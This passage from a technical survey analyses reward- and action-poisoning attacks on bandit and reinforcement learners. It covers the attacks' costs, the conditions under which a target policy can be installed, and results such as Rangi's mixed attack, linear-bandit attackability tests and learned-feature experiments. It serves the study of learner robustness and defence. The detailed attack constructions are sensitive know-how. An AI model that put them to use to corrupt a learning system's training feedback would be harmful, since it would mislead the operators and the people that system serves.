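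Liu and Lai avoid the extra factor of H in their analysis of action poisoning by requiring a margin in every state. Whenever the learner takes a non-target action, the attacker replaces it with the action that has the lowest Q-value under the target policy. The margin is then the same gap Δ as in their bound for an attacker who has to learn the environment. Liu and Lai prove that the expected cost and loss are both at most R(T)/Δ. When several agents learn at once, one agent's mistake can require the attacker to change every agent's feedback. For m agents, Liu and Lai bound the loss by m · R(T)/g and the cost by m² · R(T)/g.

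The argument also extends to tasks that never end. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who can change both rewards and transition probabilities. They define the margin as the target policy's lead in long-run average reward. A task with nine states and two actions has 511 policies other than the target, but the attacker only has to make the target beat the nine that differ from it in a single state. The expected number of off-target steps is then at most the sum of R(T) and a constant, divided by the margin.

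In simulations against a planner, which receives the whole altered environment at once, an attack that could alter anything had a much lower cost than one that left the target policy's rewards and transitions unchanged. Against a learner, whose environment has to be altered throughout training, the unrestricted attack's cost grew linearly with time, like that of the push-up attack.

### A learner that never stops exploring

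An epsilon-greedy learner with a fixed exploration rate does not meet the low-regret premise. If the rate is 0.1, the two-arm learner picks A in 5% of rounds however bad A looks. An attacker who cuts the reward by 0.3 each time the learner picks A intervenes about 50,000 times in a million rounds, at a cost of 15,000. Over a hundred million rounds, the attacker intervenes about 5 million times, at a cost of 1.5 million. The cost and the loss both grow linearly with the number of rounds, so the attack fails by the formal definition, even though the learner picks B in 95% of rounds.

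The cost depends on the sum of the exploration rates over training. Jun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost that grows with this sum, using an attack that makes the learner pick the target whenever it isn't exploring. The sum grows like T if the rate is fixed, and like log T if the rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In the second case, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) shows that a logarithmic cost is also necessary.

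Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, consider an attacker who inserts fake records before the learner starts. Against UCB, enough fake records for arm A shrink that arm's exploration bonus before the first live round. Epsilon-greedy explores on a schedule that ignores how often it has tried each arm, so the attacker can't use fake records to reduce its exploration in advance. The guarantee for their attack on epsilon-greedy therefore requires the sum of the exploration rates to grow sublinearly.

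In simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues attacked UCRL, a learner with a no-regret guarantee, and Q-learning with its exploration parameter fixed at 0.001. The average attack cost per step and the share of off-target steps kept falling for UCRL but levelled off for Q-learning.

A linear cost is still small when the learner explores this rarely. In the two-arm example, a learner with an exploration rate of 0.001 chooses A about once in 2,000 rounds, which costs the attacker about 150 over a million rounds. Over the same period, the limit on the cost of steering a learner with regret of √T is 3,000. That limit grows more slowly than the linear cost, but the linear cost doesn't exceed it until training passes 400 million rounds. In a shorter run, the learner with linear regret may well cost less to steer.

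An operator may have good reasons to keep a learner exploring at a constant rate, such as protecting privacy. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) analyses a learner with a constant privacy cap, which limits how many times more likely the learner can be to choose one arm than another. With two arms and a cap of 3 on the logarithm of this ratio, the learner has to explore in about 9.5% of rounds. Its regret bound contains a term equal to the exploration rate times T. An operator who accepts this regret to protect privacy also makes the attacker's cost grow linearly with T.

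Constant exploration does not protect the trained policy. If the operator switches exploration off at the end, a learner under the drag-down attack picks B every time. But it does help the learner recover if training continues after the attacker leaves. Suppose the attacker stops after a million rounds, when A's recorded average is 0.4. The average rises to 0.5 once the learner has tried A half as many times again with genuine rewards. At a fixed exploration rate, this takes another 500,000 rounds. If exploration shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the number of tries grows with the logarithm of time, and A's average doesn't reach 0.5 until about round one billion.

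### Where the premises can fail

Several obstacles can prevent the attacker from creating a margin. If the target already earns close to the lowest possible reward, the attacker has little room to push the other arms below it. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues with film ratings, the target's mean reward was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when the attacker set every other film's reward to 0, a UCB learner picked other films in nearly half of the 1 million rounds. An attacker who can only swap actions has no margin if the target is the worst action available. When actions share features, lowering one action's reward can also lower the target's. An attacker who doesn't know the environment may cut rewards by too little to create a margin.

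The limit on the cost of each intervention matters less for the growth rate, as long as rewards have a fixed range. A detector that catches large changes restricts the attacker to smaller ones, and these may leave too small a margin.

The premise of low regret can fail for reasons other than constant exploration. An attacker who learns the environment during training changes tactics, so the learner faces an environment that keeps shifting. Liu and Lai therefore have to assume a bound on dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode. This is generally a stronger assumption than ordinary low regret. Robust learners deliberately give up some performance in the altered environment in case its rewards are false. The premise does not apply to learners that train on stored data. Regret guarantees are weaker for deep reinforcement learning, so the prediction of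 low attack costs is plausible there but needs experimental support.

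## When changing only rewards or only actions fails

The low-cost argument holds only if the attacker can make every alternative look worse than the target without changing the target's own rewards. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, cutting every other arm's reward to 0 is almost always enough. In a task with several steps, an attacker who changes only rewards can remove the reward for a wrong action, but the learner still reaches the next state, and from there it may collect more reward than the target policy would have earned in total.

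If the environment has finitely many states and the attacker can set the reward for each state and action separately, a simple test shows whether this problem arises. (When actions share features, the attacker loses this freedom.) Let V†ₕ(s) be the total that the target policy earns from state s at step h to the end of the episode. Suppose the attacker cuts every off-target reward to 0, the lowest allowed value, and leaves the target's rewards alone. The target policy then looks strictly best if and only if, for every state s, step h and off-target action,

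V†ₕ(s) > average of V†ₕ₊₁ over the states to which the off-target action can lead

In a bandit nothing follows the first choice, so the right-hand side is 0 and the target passes whenever its mean reward is positive.

### A wrong turn that pays off later

In their 2022 paper, Rangi and colleagues construct a small environment that fails this test. It has two states, and each episode has two steps. One action stays in the current state and the other switches to the other state, with these average rewards:

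| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second state | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker's target policy is always to stay, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from the first state. If the learner instead switches at the first step and stays at the second, the attacker can cut the reward for switching from 1 to 0. But the target policy also stays in the second state, so the attacker has to leave that reward at 0.6. Switching and then staying therefore earns 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the target policy earns, and the attacker can't lower it any further.

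The learner's low regret now works against the attacker. Suppose every episode begins in the first state and the attacker cuts all off-target rewards to 0. Each episode in which the learner doesn't switch at the first step adds at least 0.1 to its regret. If its regret is at most √T, the learner fails to switch in at most 10,000 of a million episodes. In each of the remaining episodes, at least 990,000 in total, the learner switches and canceling the reward adds 1 to the attack cost. The attack cost therefore grows linearly with T, and the learner still doesn't follow the target.

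### What the result assumes

The result depends on the lower limit on rewards. If the attacker may report negative rewards, a reward of −0.2 for switching lowers the detour's total to 0.4, and the target leads by 0.1. Each wrong turn then costs the attacker 1.2, so the total over a million episodes is at most 12,000 under the same regret bound. Rangi and colleagues prove that with unbounded rewards an attacker can install any target policy at a cost of order √T, up to logarithms, against any learner whose regret is of that order. The penalty has to outweigh everything the wrong action can lead to, so it may have to grow with the length of the episode. Liu and Lai (2023) point out that rewards outside the usual range are easy to detect. In this environment, an operator who rejects negative rewards would raise the attack's cost from sublinear to linear in training time.

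Another assumption is that the attacker never alters the reward for a target action, even in a state that the target policy never visits. If every episode begins in the first state, a learner that follows the target never sees the second one. An attacker who ignores the rule there can cut both of its rewards to 0, so a wrong first step earns nothing. The target then leads by 0.5 at the first step and by 0.25 at the second, and the total attack cost is at most four times the learner's regret, or 4,000 over a million episodes. The attack by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ignores the rule in such unvisited states. They report a best possible margin of −0.1 for the example, which assumes that the target policy can visit the second state.

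The target policy visits the second state if half of the episodes begin there. The learner then collects the reward of 0.6 in each of those episodes while following the target policy. Lowering that reward to 0.4 at the second step would make the target policy look best from both states. The attack would then succeed, but it would cost 0.2 in about half of all episodes, or about 100,000 over a million episodes, so its cost would grow linearly. The example therefore rules out only attacks with sublinear cost, and only if the target policy visits the tempting state.

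### Limits on the size of each change

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study a different limit, under which the attacker can change each reward by at most D. Within that limit, the attacker may report any reward and may alter the target's rewards too. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step. It discounts future rewards, so a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value, where γ is below 1.

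Changing every reward by D shifts a Q-value by D + γD + γ²D + …, which adds up to D/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack can keep the learner's estimates further than this from their true values in the long run. An attacker who raises one action's value and lowers another's can therefore overturn a lead of at most 2D/(1 − γ). Let L be the largest lead, over all states, of the best action over the best action the attacker would accept. Then

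- if D < (1 − γ)L/2, the learner eventually departs from the target in at least one state, whatever the attacker does;
- if D > (1 + γ)L/2, some attack makes the learner prefer the target in all but a finite number of steps.

For γ = 0.9, the second threshold is 19 times the first. In one example, a learner moves along a chain of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at one end gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall at the other end. The thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. The theory doesn't settle whether attacks succeed at limits between them, but in simulations attacks with a limit of 0.1 worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers choose rewards that make the best action much better than the others, because a larger gap raises both thresholds.

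These results concern whether an attack succeeds, not how much it costs. Zhang and colleagues use "attack cost" to mean the number of steps on which the learner's table disagrees with the target, which measures attack loss. The attack used to prove the second threshold raises the values of target actions and lowers the others. In general, the attacker has to keep changing rewards after the learner has adopted the target, so the total reward change grows linearly with training time.

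That attack is also slow. It is non-adaptive, meaning that each change depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The attacker has to wait for the learner to reach every state where its behaviour needs changing, which can take time exponential in the number of states if the learner explores at random. An adaptive attacker also observes the learner's Q-table and can use rewards to steer the learner towards particular states. The adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues first leads the learner to the target state furthest from the start, teaches it the desired action there, and then moves on to the next target state without undoing its earlier work. If the attacker targets only a few states and can make changes as large as needed, the time grows polynomially with the number of states in grid-like environments.

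On the five-state chain, the learner was off target for an average of 30.4 steps out of 100,000 under the adaptive attack, compared with 9,430 under the non-adaptive one. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, which could change each reward by up to 1, while the non-adaptive attack could change it by at most 0.2. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. A fairer test used chains of 3 to 12 states and gave both kinds of attack a limit of 2. The time off target grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain for the best non-adaptive attack found, and linearly for the adaptive ones.

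### Changing only actions

An attacker who changes only actions can submit the target action whenever the learner chooses a different one. The learner's choice then gives the same reward and leads to the same states as the target action, so the two are tied in any environment. To make the target action look better to the learner, the attacker needs a worse action to submit instead.

The α-portion attack, which Liu and Lai introduced in 2021, generalises the action poisoning described earlier, in which the attacker replaces every off-target action with the one that has the lowest Q-value under the target policy. The attacker now submits this worst action with probability α and the target action otherwise. In the learner's eyes, every off-target action is then worth

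(1 − α) · V† + α · (lowest Q-value) = V† − α · gap

where the gap is the difference between V† and the lowest Q-value in that state. The earlier limit of R(T)/Δ on the expected cost and loss, where Δ is the smallest gap, therefore becomes R(T)/(αΔ).

Suppose the two-arm example has a third arm that gives a reward of 0.2, which is 0.3 less than the 0.5 from the target, B. With α = 1, arm A also appears to give 0.2, and a learner with regret of at most √T makes at most 3,333 off-target picks in a million rounds. With α = 0.5, A appears to give 0.35 and the limit doubles. An attacker who knows the environment has no reason to choose an α below 1. Liu and Lai also give a limit that holds with a chosen probability rather than on average. At 99% probability and α = 1, that limit is about 3,790 picks here.

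The attack fails without the third arm. If the learner picks A, the attacker can submit either A, which pays 0.7, or B, which pays 0.5, and neither makes A look worse than B. Liu and Lai therefore assume that the target is not the worst policy, meaning that in every state and at every step some action has a lower Q-value than the target action. Their guarantee no longer holds if even one state lacks such an action.

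With only two actions, this condition requires the target action to beat the alternative in every state and at every step, and a policy with this property is already optimal. An attacker who doesn't tamper with target actions therefore can't use the α-portion attack to install a bad policy on a learner with two actions.

In Rangi and colleagues' environment, if the learner tries to switch in the first state, an attacker who can change only actions has two options. It can allow the switch, which earns the learner a total of 1.6 if it then stays, or submit "stay" instead, which earns it 0.5. The target also earns 0.5, so the attacker can at best create a tie. Rangi and colleagues conclude that changing only actions can't guarantee success, but this result is weaker than the one for rewards, where the target earned strictly less than the alternative. With a tie, the learner may or may not follow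 the target, and its regret bound doesn't limit how often it departs.

### Changing both

An attacker who changes only rewards can't alter where a wrong action leads, while one who changes only actions can't push that action's reward below that of the worst action. The combined attack by Rangi and colleagues changes both. Whenever the learner departs from the target, the attacker submits the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner then moves as if it had obeyed, so a wrong action brings no later gain and loses the target's immediate reward. The next table applies each attack to an episode that begins in the first state.

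| What the attacker does when the learner switches | Stay, then stay | Switch, then stay | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Cuts the reward to 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Submits "stay" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Submits "stay" and cuts the reward to 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cuts the reward to −0.2, if allowed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The attack requires a positive margin, where the margin is the smallest average reward that the target policy earns at any state and step. It requires no knowledge of the environment. If the learner's regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, so are the number of changed actions, the number of changed rewards and the summed reward change. Against some learners, an attacker must make changes of at least this order.

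In the example, each wrong step in the first state adds 1 to the attack's cost for changing the action and 0.25 for changing the reward. With regret of at most √T, the learner takes at most 4,000 such steps in a million episodes, for a total cost of at most 5,000. Rangi and colleagues also describe a subtler version, in which the attacker reports slightly less than the target's average reward instead of 0. If the difference is 0.1, the reported reward of 0.15 looks less suspicious, but the learner can take up to 10,000 wrong steps, which raises the maximum total cost to 11,000.

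The environment carries out the target policy from the first episode, before the learner has learned anything. If the actions were treatments, every patient would receive the attacker's choice from the start. Training benefits the attacker because the learner soon chooses the target policy by itself, so the attacker rarely has to intervene.

### Several learners

When several learners share an environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do. In their 2023 paper, Liu and Lai require the attacker to make the target policies the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of policies from which no learner can gain by deviating alone. The target policies must also have a large enough advantage over the alternatives that the learners don't settle on something close to another equilibrium. Liu and Lai construct one game in which attacks that change only actions fail, and another in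 which attacks that change only rewards fail.

The first game has two learners, one state and one step. If both cooperate, each receives 1. If only one does, each receives 0.5, and if both defect, each receives 0.1. The attacker wants both to defect. Replacing actions can't bring any reward below 0.1, so the attacker can't make mutual defection look better than the alternatives without also replacing actions when both learners defect. To create a lead of a fixed size, the attacker has to do this in a fixed share of rounds, so the cost grows linearly with the number of rounds.

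The game for rewards has a second step and uses the same mechanism as the example of Rangi and colleagues. The target is again for both learners to defect everywhere. Defecting at the first step gives each learner a reward of 0.2. It leads with probability 0.9 to a poor state, where defecting gives 0.1, and otherwise to a good state, where defecting gives 0.9. Any other choice at the first step swaps these probabilities. Under the target behavior, each learner's expected total reward is 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.38. A learner that deviates only at the first step can still expect 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.82, even if the attacker cuts its immediate reward to 0.

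Liu and Lai allow the attacker to change the target's rewards, but show that it must keep making substantial changes throughout training. If it alters the rewards for defecting at the second step by no more than 0.1, it has to raise the first-step reward from 0.2 to at least 0.48 in nearly every episode. If it makes larger alterations at the second step, those also recur at a constant rate. Both proofs assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule based on the current state and actions, and the proof for rewards also assumes that average rewards stay between 0 and 1.

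Changing only rewards or only actions is enough for some targets. An attacker can change only actions if, in every state and at every step, some combination of actions is worse than the target for every learner. Suppose the attacker in the one-step game wants the first learner to cooperate and the second to defect, which gives each a reward of 0.5. Both learners do worse if both defect. If neither learner takes its target action, the attacker submits the target combination half of the time and "both defect" otherwise, so each learner averages 0.3. If exactly one does, the attacker submits the target combination three quarters of the time, so each averages 0.4. Each learner therefore gains 0.1 by taking its target action, whatever the other does.

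For m learners, this attack costs at most 2m³ · R(T)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the target and the worse combination. The bound for games with several steps also requires the gap at each step to be at least the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps.

Changing only rewards is sufficient if the target's reward at each step exceeds the range of all average rewards multiplied by the number of steps remaining. The attacker can then lower the reward for a wrong action enough to outweigh any later rewards it could lead to. If all rewards lie between 0.8 and 0.95, a target reward of 0.8 is enough with five steps remaining. If they range from 0.2 to 0.8, even a target reward of 0.8 is enough only when one step remains. Liu and Lai acknowledge that the conditions for reward-only and action-only attacks may be too strict to hold in practice.

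The mixed attack needs neither condition. Whenever a learner deviates from its target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0 to the learner. The cost is at most 2m · R(T)/r, where r is the smallest average reward that any learner earns under the target and must be positive. If the target is one cooperator and one defector and regret is √T, this limit is 8,000 over a million rounds, compared with 40,000 for the attack on actions.

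Liu and Lai simulated ten million episodes of the two-step game with learners that use V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately. When the target was defection everywhere, the cost and loss grew sublinearly for the mixed attack but linearly for the action-only and reward-only attacks. When the attacker chose a target that met both conditions, cost and loss grew sublinearly for all three attacks.

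### Small changes to the target

The cost can stay sublinear even if the target isn't left alone, though leaving it alone is convenient. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies a designer who changes the payoffs of a repeated game, for example through taxes and subsidies. The designer may be malicious, or may want everyone to contribute to a common good when the original game rewards free-riding.

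If the target's payoffs are not at the edge of the allowed range, the designer can leave them unchanged and make any departure from the target reduce the departing player's payoff. With two players, a player who departs alone receives a fixed amount less than the target payoff, and the other player receives the same amount more. Following the target is then each player's best choice whatever the other does, and the designer's cost grows at the same rate as the players' regret.

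If the target already gives a player the lowest possible payoff, the attacker can't make other actions give less. Ma and colleagues solve this by temporarily raising the target's payoff. They start from a game in which the target has a higher payoff and a clear lead over the alternatives, and gradually blend it into one in which every outcome gives the target's original payoff. The lead shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds grows faster than the players' regret. The change to the target's payoff shrinks at the same rate, so its total remains sublinear. If regret is of order √T and the lead shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), both the cost and the number of off-target rounds are at most of order T^(3/4).

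The same idea can break the tie that defeats action poisoning in the two-arm example. The attacker submits B whenever the learner picks A, and submits A with probability t^(−1/4) when the learner picks B. The second swap lifts B's apparent average slightly above 0.5. This works against a learner such as Exp3, whose regret bound also covers rewards that change over time. If regret is at most √T, the attacker changes at most about 200,000 actions in a million rounds (20%) and 6.3 million in a hundred million (6.3%). The number of changed actions grows sublinearly, but the attack still requires far more tampering than the drag-down attack on rewards.

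If episodes can begin in either state of Rangi and colleagues' environment, an attacker who can alter only rewards doesn't benefit from making smaller changes over time. The target is then behind by 0.1, and the attacker has to make up this difference for as long as training lasts.

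## How shared features make some environments costly to attack

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can set the reward for each action separately. This is rarely possible when the learner has thousands of options. A news site, for example, can describe each article by features such as topic and length, and estimate how much each feature adds to the reward. A click on one article then changes the site's predictions for all articles with similar features. An attacker who lowers the rewards for one article also lowers the predictions for others, possibly including the article they want to promote.

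### A linear bandit with three treatments

In a linear bandit, each arm has a known list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features. All arms share the same weights, which the learner has to estimate. Suppose treatments A and B are two drugs, and treatment C combines 40% of a dose of each. Each drug's effect is proportional to its dose, and the weights are 0.7 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B.

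| Arm | Dose of first drug | Dose of second drug | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

If the target is B, the attacker can again lower A's average from 0.7 to 0.4. In an ordinary bandit, C could stay at 0.48. Here, no pair of weights produces averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.48, and the learner's regret guarantee assumes that such a pair exists. So the attacker also has to lower C's average by 0.12, to 0.36. B then leads by 0.1, and the limit on the attack's cost is the same as with two arms.

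If the target is C, the attacker has to leave C's average at 0.48, so the two altered weights must add up to 1.2. The larger one is then at least 0.6, so A or B looks better than C by at least 0.12. The table shows some of the attacker's options.

| Target | Altered weights | A | B | C | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
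| C | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | −0.42 |

Changing C's own rewards helps only if the attacker is allowed to report negative rewards. With both weights at −0.1, A and B average −0.1 and C averages −0.08, so C leads by 0.02. But the attacker must then change the reward by 0.56 each time the agent picks C, which adds up to nearly 560,000 over a million rounds.

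The attacker could also report rewards that fit no pair of weights, but this doesn't work against LinUCB, a standard learner for linear bandits. LinUCB fits the weights to its data and scores each arm by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Since C is 40% of A plus 40% of B, its score can't exceed 40% of A's score plus 40% of B's, and so can't exceed 80% of the larger one. As long as all reported rewards are zero or more, at least one of those two scores is positive, so LinUCB never picks C, however much the attacker changes the rewards.

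This intrinsic robustness protects only learners that use the shared features. UCB1 treats the three treatments as unrelated arms, so the attacker can lower both A and B to 0.38 and leave C ahead by 0.1. UCB1's regret theorem implies a total attack cost of less than 4,900 over a million rounds. The environment still counts as unattackable for target C, because the definition of attackable requires attacks to succeed against every no-regret learner, and they fail against LinUCB.

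### The condition for linear bandits

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turn this kind of calculation into a general test. Let θ be the true weights, θ′ the altered weights, x the features of the target and xₐ those of another arm. A dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The test looks for the largest margin ε such that

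- x · θ′ ≥ ε + xₐ · θ′ for every other arm a,
- x · θ′ = x · θ,
- the length of θ′ is at most 1.

The environment is attackable for this target if and only if the largest ε is positive. The equality leaves the target's average reward unchanged, so the attacker can change the weights only in ways that cancel out for the target. In the example, the largest ε is −0.12 for target C. For target B it is about 0.65, because the limit on length lets the attacker push the first drug's weight down to −0.87. If rewards can't be negative, the largest ε for B is 0.3.

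When the optimum is positive, the attacker reports rewards generated from θ′ whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target. The altered environment is still a linear bandit, and the target has the highest expected reward in it, so the argument from low regret applies. Wang and colleagues also add random noise to the false rewards to make them look natural.

To prove the other direction, they assume that a sublinear-cost attack makes LinUCB pick the target in nearly every round and derive a contradiction. Nearly all of the learner's data then consists of genuine rewards from the target, so its prediction for the target approaches the true average. The target's uncertainty bonus shrinks towards zero, while the bonuses of the rarely tried arms shrink more slowly. For LinUCB to keep choosing the target, the target's predicted reward must therefore be strictly higher than the others'.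 The learner's own estimated weights would then pass the test with a positive margin. This is impossible if the optimum is zero or negative, so the environment is unattackable in both cases.

An ordinary bandit is the special case where each arm has its own feature, so the attacker can lower any other arm's reward without affecting the target arm. This is why ordinary bandits were so easy to attack in the previous sections.

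Adding an arm can make an attackable environment robust, even if the new arm's true reward is no higher than the target's. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the target has features (0, 1) and the other arms have (1, 2) and (−1, 2). With both weights at 1, the average rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The features of the two other arms add up to four times the target's, so their rewards must also add up to four times the target's, and one of them always looks at least twice as good as the target. Without the third arm, the attacker could imitate weights of −2 and 1, which would lower the second arm's reward to 0 and leave the target's at 1.

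In simulations with 30 arms and 10 features, the attack steered both LinUCB and a learner designed to resist corruption, at a cost that grew sublinearly over 10,000 rounds. The researchers redrew the environment until it was attackable, so the results support only the positive half of the theorem, that attackable environments can be attacked at sublinear cost.

### Choosing combinations of parts

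Shared features also arise when a learner chooses a combination of parts, such as the roads in a route, and sees the result for each part. Two routes that include the same road share the result for that road. Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, study this setting and measure attack cost by the number of results the attacker alters.

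Treating every combination of parts as a separate arm would give a cost bound proportional to the number of combinations. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 parts out of 30, so this bound would exceed the length of most training runs and be useless. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require both that the cost be sublinear and that the training length at which the guarantee takes effect grow only polynomially with the number of parts, the size of a combination and the inverse of the smallest probability of observing a part.

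Their test sets every part outside the target to its worst possible value and checks whether the target still wins:

gap = target's reward − best reward of any other combination after this change

The target is attackable if the gap is positive and unattackable if it is negative. This classification excludes a gap of exactly zero, because the outcome then depends on how the learner breaks ties.

Suppose that each road's cost lies between 0 and 1 and that the attacker wants drivers to take a route of four roads costing 0.2 each. The only alternative is a single direct road. If the attacker raises the direct road's cost to 1, the target route is better by 0.2, since it costs 0.8. But if the four roads cost 0.4 each, the target route costs 1.6, and raising the direct road's cost to the maximum still leaves the direct road better by 0.6.

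This problem disappears if all combinations have the same number of parts. In the minimum spanning tree problem, the learner looks for the set of links that connects all points in a network at the lowest total cost. Every such set has the same number of links, so raising the cost of all links outside the target to 1 ensures that no other set has a lower total cost than the target. The same holds for a model of search rankings in which a user clicks on the first attractive item. Apart from ties, every target in these two problems is attackable.

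Balasubramanian and colleagues tested routes on a network of 1,892 nodes drawn from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. For 100 randomly generated target routes, the attack cost grew sublinearly and the learner picked the target at a steady rate. For 100 targets constructed to be unattackable, the cost grew linearly and the number of times the learner picked the target hardly rose.

### The convex program for tasks with several steps

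Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features of the state and action. Q-values are then linear in the same features. An MDP with a separate reward for each state-action pair is again a special case, with one feature per pair.

Let φ(s, a) be the features of action a in state s, θₕ the true reward weights at step h and θ′ₕ the altered ones. Q′ is the Q-function of the target policy under the altered rewards, and a† is the target action in state s. The program chooses the altered weights for all steps to make ε as large as possible, subject to

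- Q′ₕ(s, a†) ≥ ε + Q′ₕ(s, a) for every other action a,
- φ(s, a†) · θ′ₕ = φ(s, a†) · θₕ,
- length of θ′ₕ ≤ √d.

The first two conditions apply at every step and in every state the target policy can reach at that step. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest ε is positive.

The inequality for Q′ includes all the reward that follows an action, so it accounts for non-target actions that lead to higher rewards later. The equality means that the attacker incurs no cost while the learner follows the target. Because features are shared, it also fixes the reward of any other action whose features are a combination of those of the target actions. The limit on length keeps the altered rewards comparable in scale to the original ones. For a fixed target policy, Q′ is linear in the altered weights, so standard software can solve the program if there are finitely many states and actions.

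The optimum of −0.1 for the two-state environment of Rangi and colleagues holds only if rewards cannot fall below 0, and the program as written does not impose that limit. With one feature for each of the four pairs, the weights can have a length of up to 2, so an attacker could report −1 for every switch and the target would lead by at least 0.9 everywhere. To apply the test to a system that rejects negative rewards, one has to add the lower limit to the program. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that their proof also works if the limit on the length of the weights is replaced by a limit on the size of each reward change.

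A finding that an environment is robust applies to only one target policy. In another version of the attack, the attacker accepts any of several actions in each state, provided that all the resulting policies visit the same states. An attacker who can't install the exact target may therefore find a similar policy that works. In the treatment example, an attacker who wants patients to receive anything but A can choose B.

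### Why a positive optimum makes attacks cheap

If the optimum is positive, the target leads by ε under the altered rewards, and the low-regret argument again shows that the cost is sublinear.

The program calculates the value of a wrong action by assuming that the learner returns to the target policy immediately afterwards. However, it does not require the target's action to look best in states that the target policy never visits, so a learner that strays into such a state may find a better action there and earn more than the program predicts. The attacker can rule this out by assuming that the learner makes the best possible choices in those states, but this makes the test stricter, and some environments that pass the original program may fail it.

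### Why a negative optimum makes attacks expensive

The other half of the proof uses LSVI-UCB, a counterpart of LinUCB for linear MDPs. After each episode, it works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits Q-values to the observed rewards plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It then takes the action with the highest sum of Q-value and bonus. Suppose an attack with sublinear cost makes this learner follow the target in nearly every episode.

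1. The learner visits each state that the target policy can reach in at least a constant share of episodes.
2. The attacker's total changes, divided by the number of episodes, tend to zero. The learner's estimates for the target actions therefore approach their true values, first at the last step and then at each earlier one.
3. The target actions have the highest scores, and their bonuses shrink to zero. Since the bonuses of other actions can't be negative, the estimated Q-values of those actions can't exceed the target's by more than a vanishing amount.
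4. The estimated Q-values correspond to a set of altered rewards that leaves the target's rewards unchanged and puts the target at least level with every alternative.

The program would then have a solution with a margin of zero or more, which contradicts a negative optimum.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe LSVI-UCB as a standard learner without defences, but their proof uses a modified version. The usual algorithm applies a constant amount of regularisation, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero. The modified version increases the regularisation in proportion to √T to keep the estimates within the limit on length. This gives a regret bound of order T^(3/4) instead of the usual √T, or about 31,600 instead of 1,000 over a million episodes, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore shows that some no-regret learner withstands low-cost attacks, but this learner has a weaker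 guarantee than the usual one.

The detailed proof covers only negative optima. For an optimum of exactly zero, the researchers argue that a successful attack would yield a solution with a positive margin. This argument covers only attacks of the type the program describes, which fix the altered rewards and leave the target's own rewards unchanged. It doesn't cover the slowly shrinking changes that Ma and colleagues use to break ties. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem for linear bandits by comparing how fast the bonuses shrink, but the proof for linear MDPs doesn't complete that comparison.

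### Experiments with learned features

Realistic control tasks are seldom linear in any obvious features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to find features in which the rewards and transitions are approximately linear. They used three simulated tasks and obtained each target policy by training a learner on a modified reward:

- In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot should run forwards. The attacker wants it to run backwards.
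- In MountainCar, a car should climb the hill on one side of a valley. The attacker wants it to climb the other.
- In Pendulum, the learner should balance a pendulum upright. The attacker wants it to stay at 90 degrees.

For each task, the researchers collected 100 learned representations that the program classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust. With full knowledge of the representation, they then attacked a learner using each one for up to 20,000 episodes and applied two tests to the outcome. The cost test checks whether the cumulative reward change grew sublinearly. The behaviour test checks whether the learner mostly did what the attacker wanted, for example whether the robot's average speed was negative. The table gives the share of representations for which the outcome matched the program's classification.

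| Task | Attackable, cost test | Attackable, behaviour test | Robust, cost test | Robust, behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The verdicts clearly help predict how an attack will go, but they are less reliable for robust cases, where the learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 7% to 12% of representations. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attack might have worked where the researchers' method failed.

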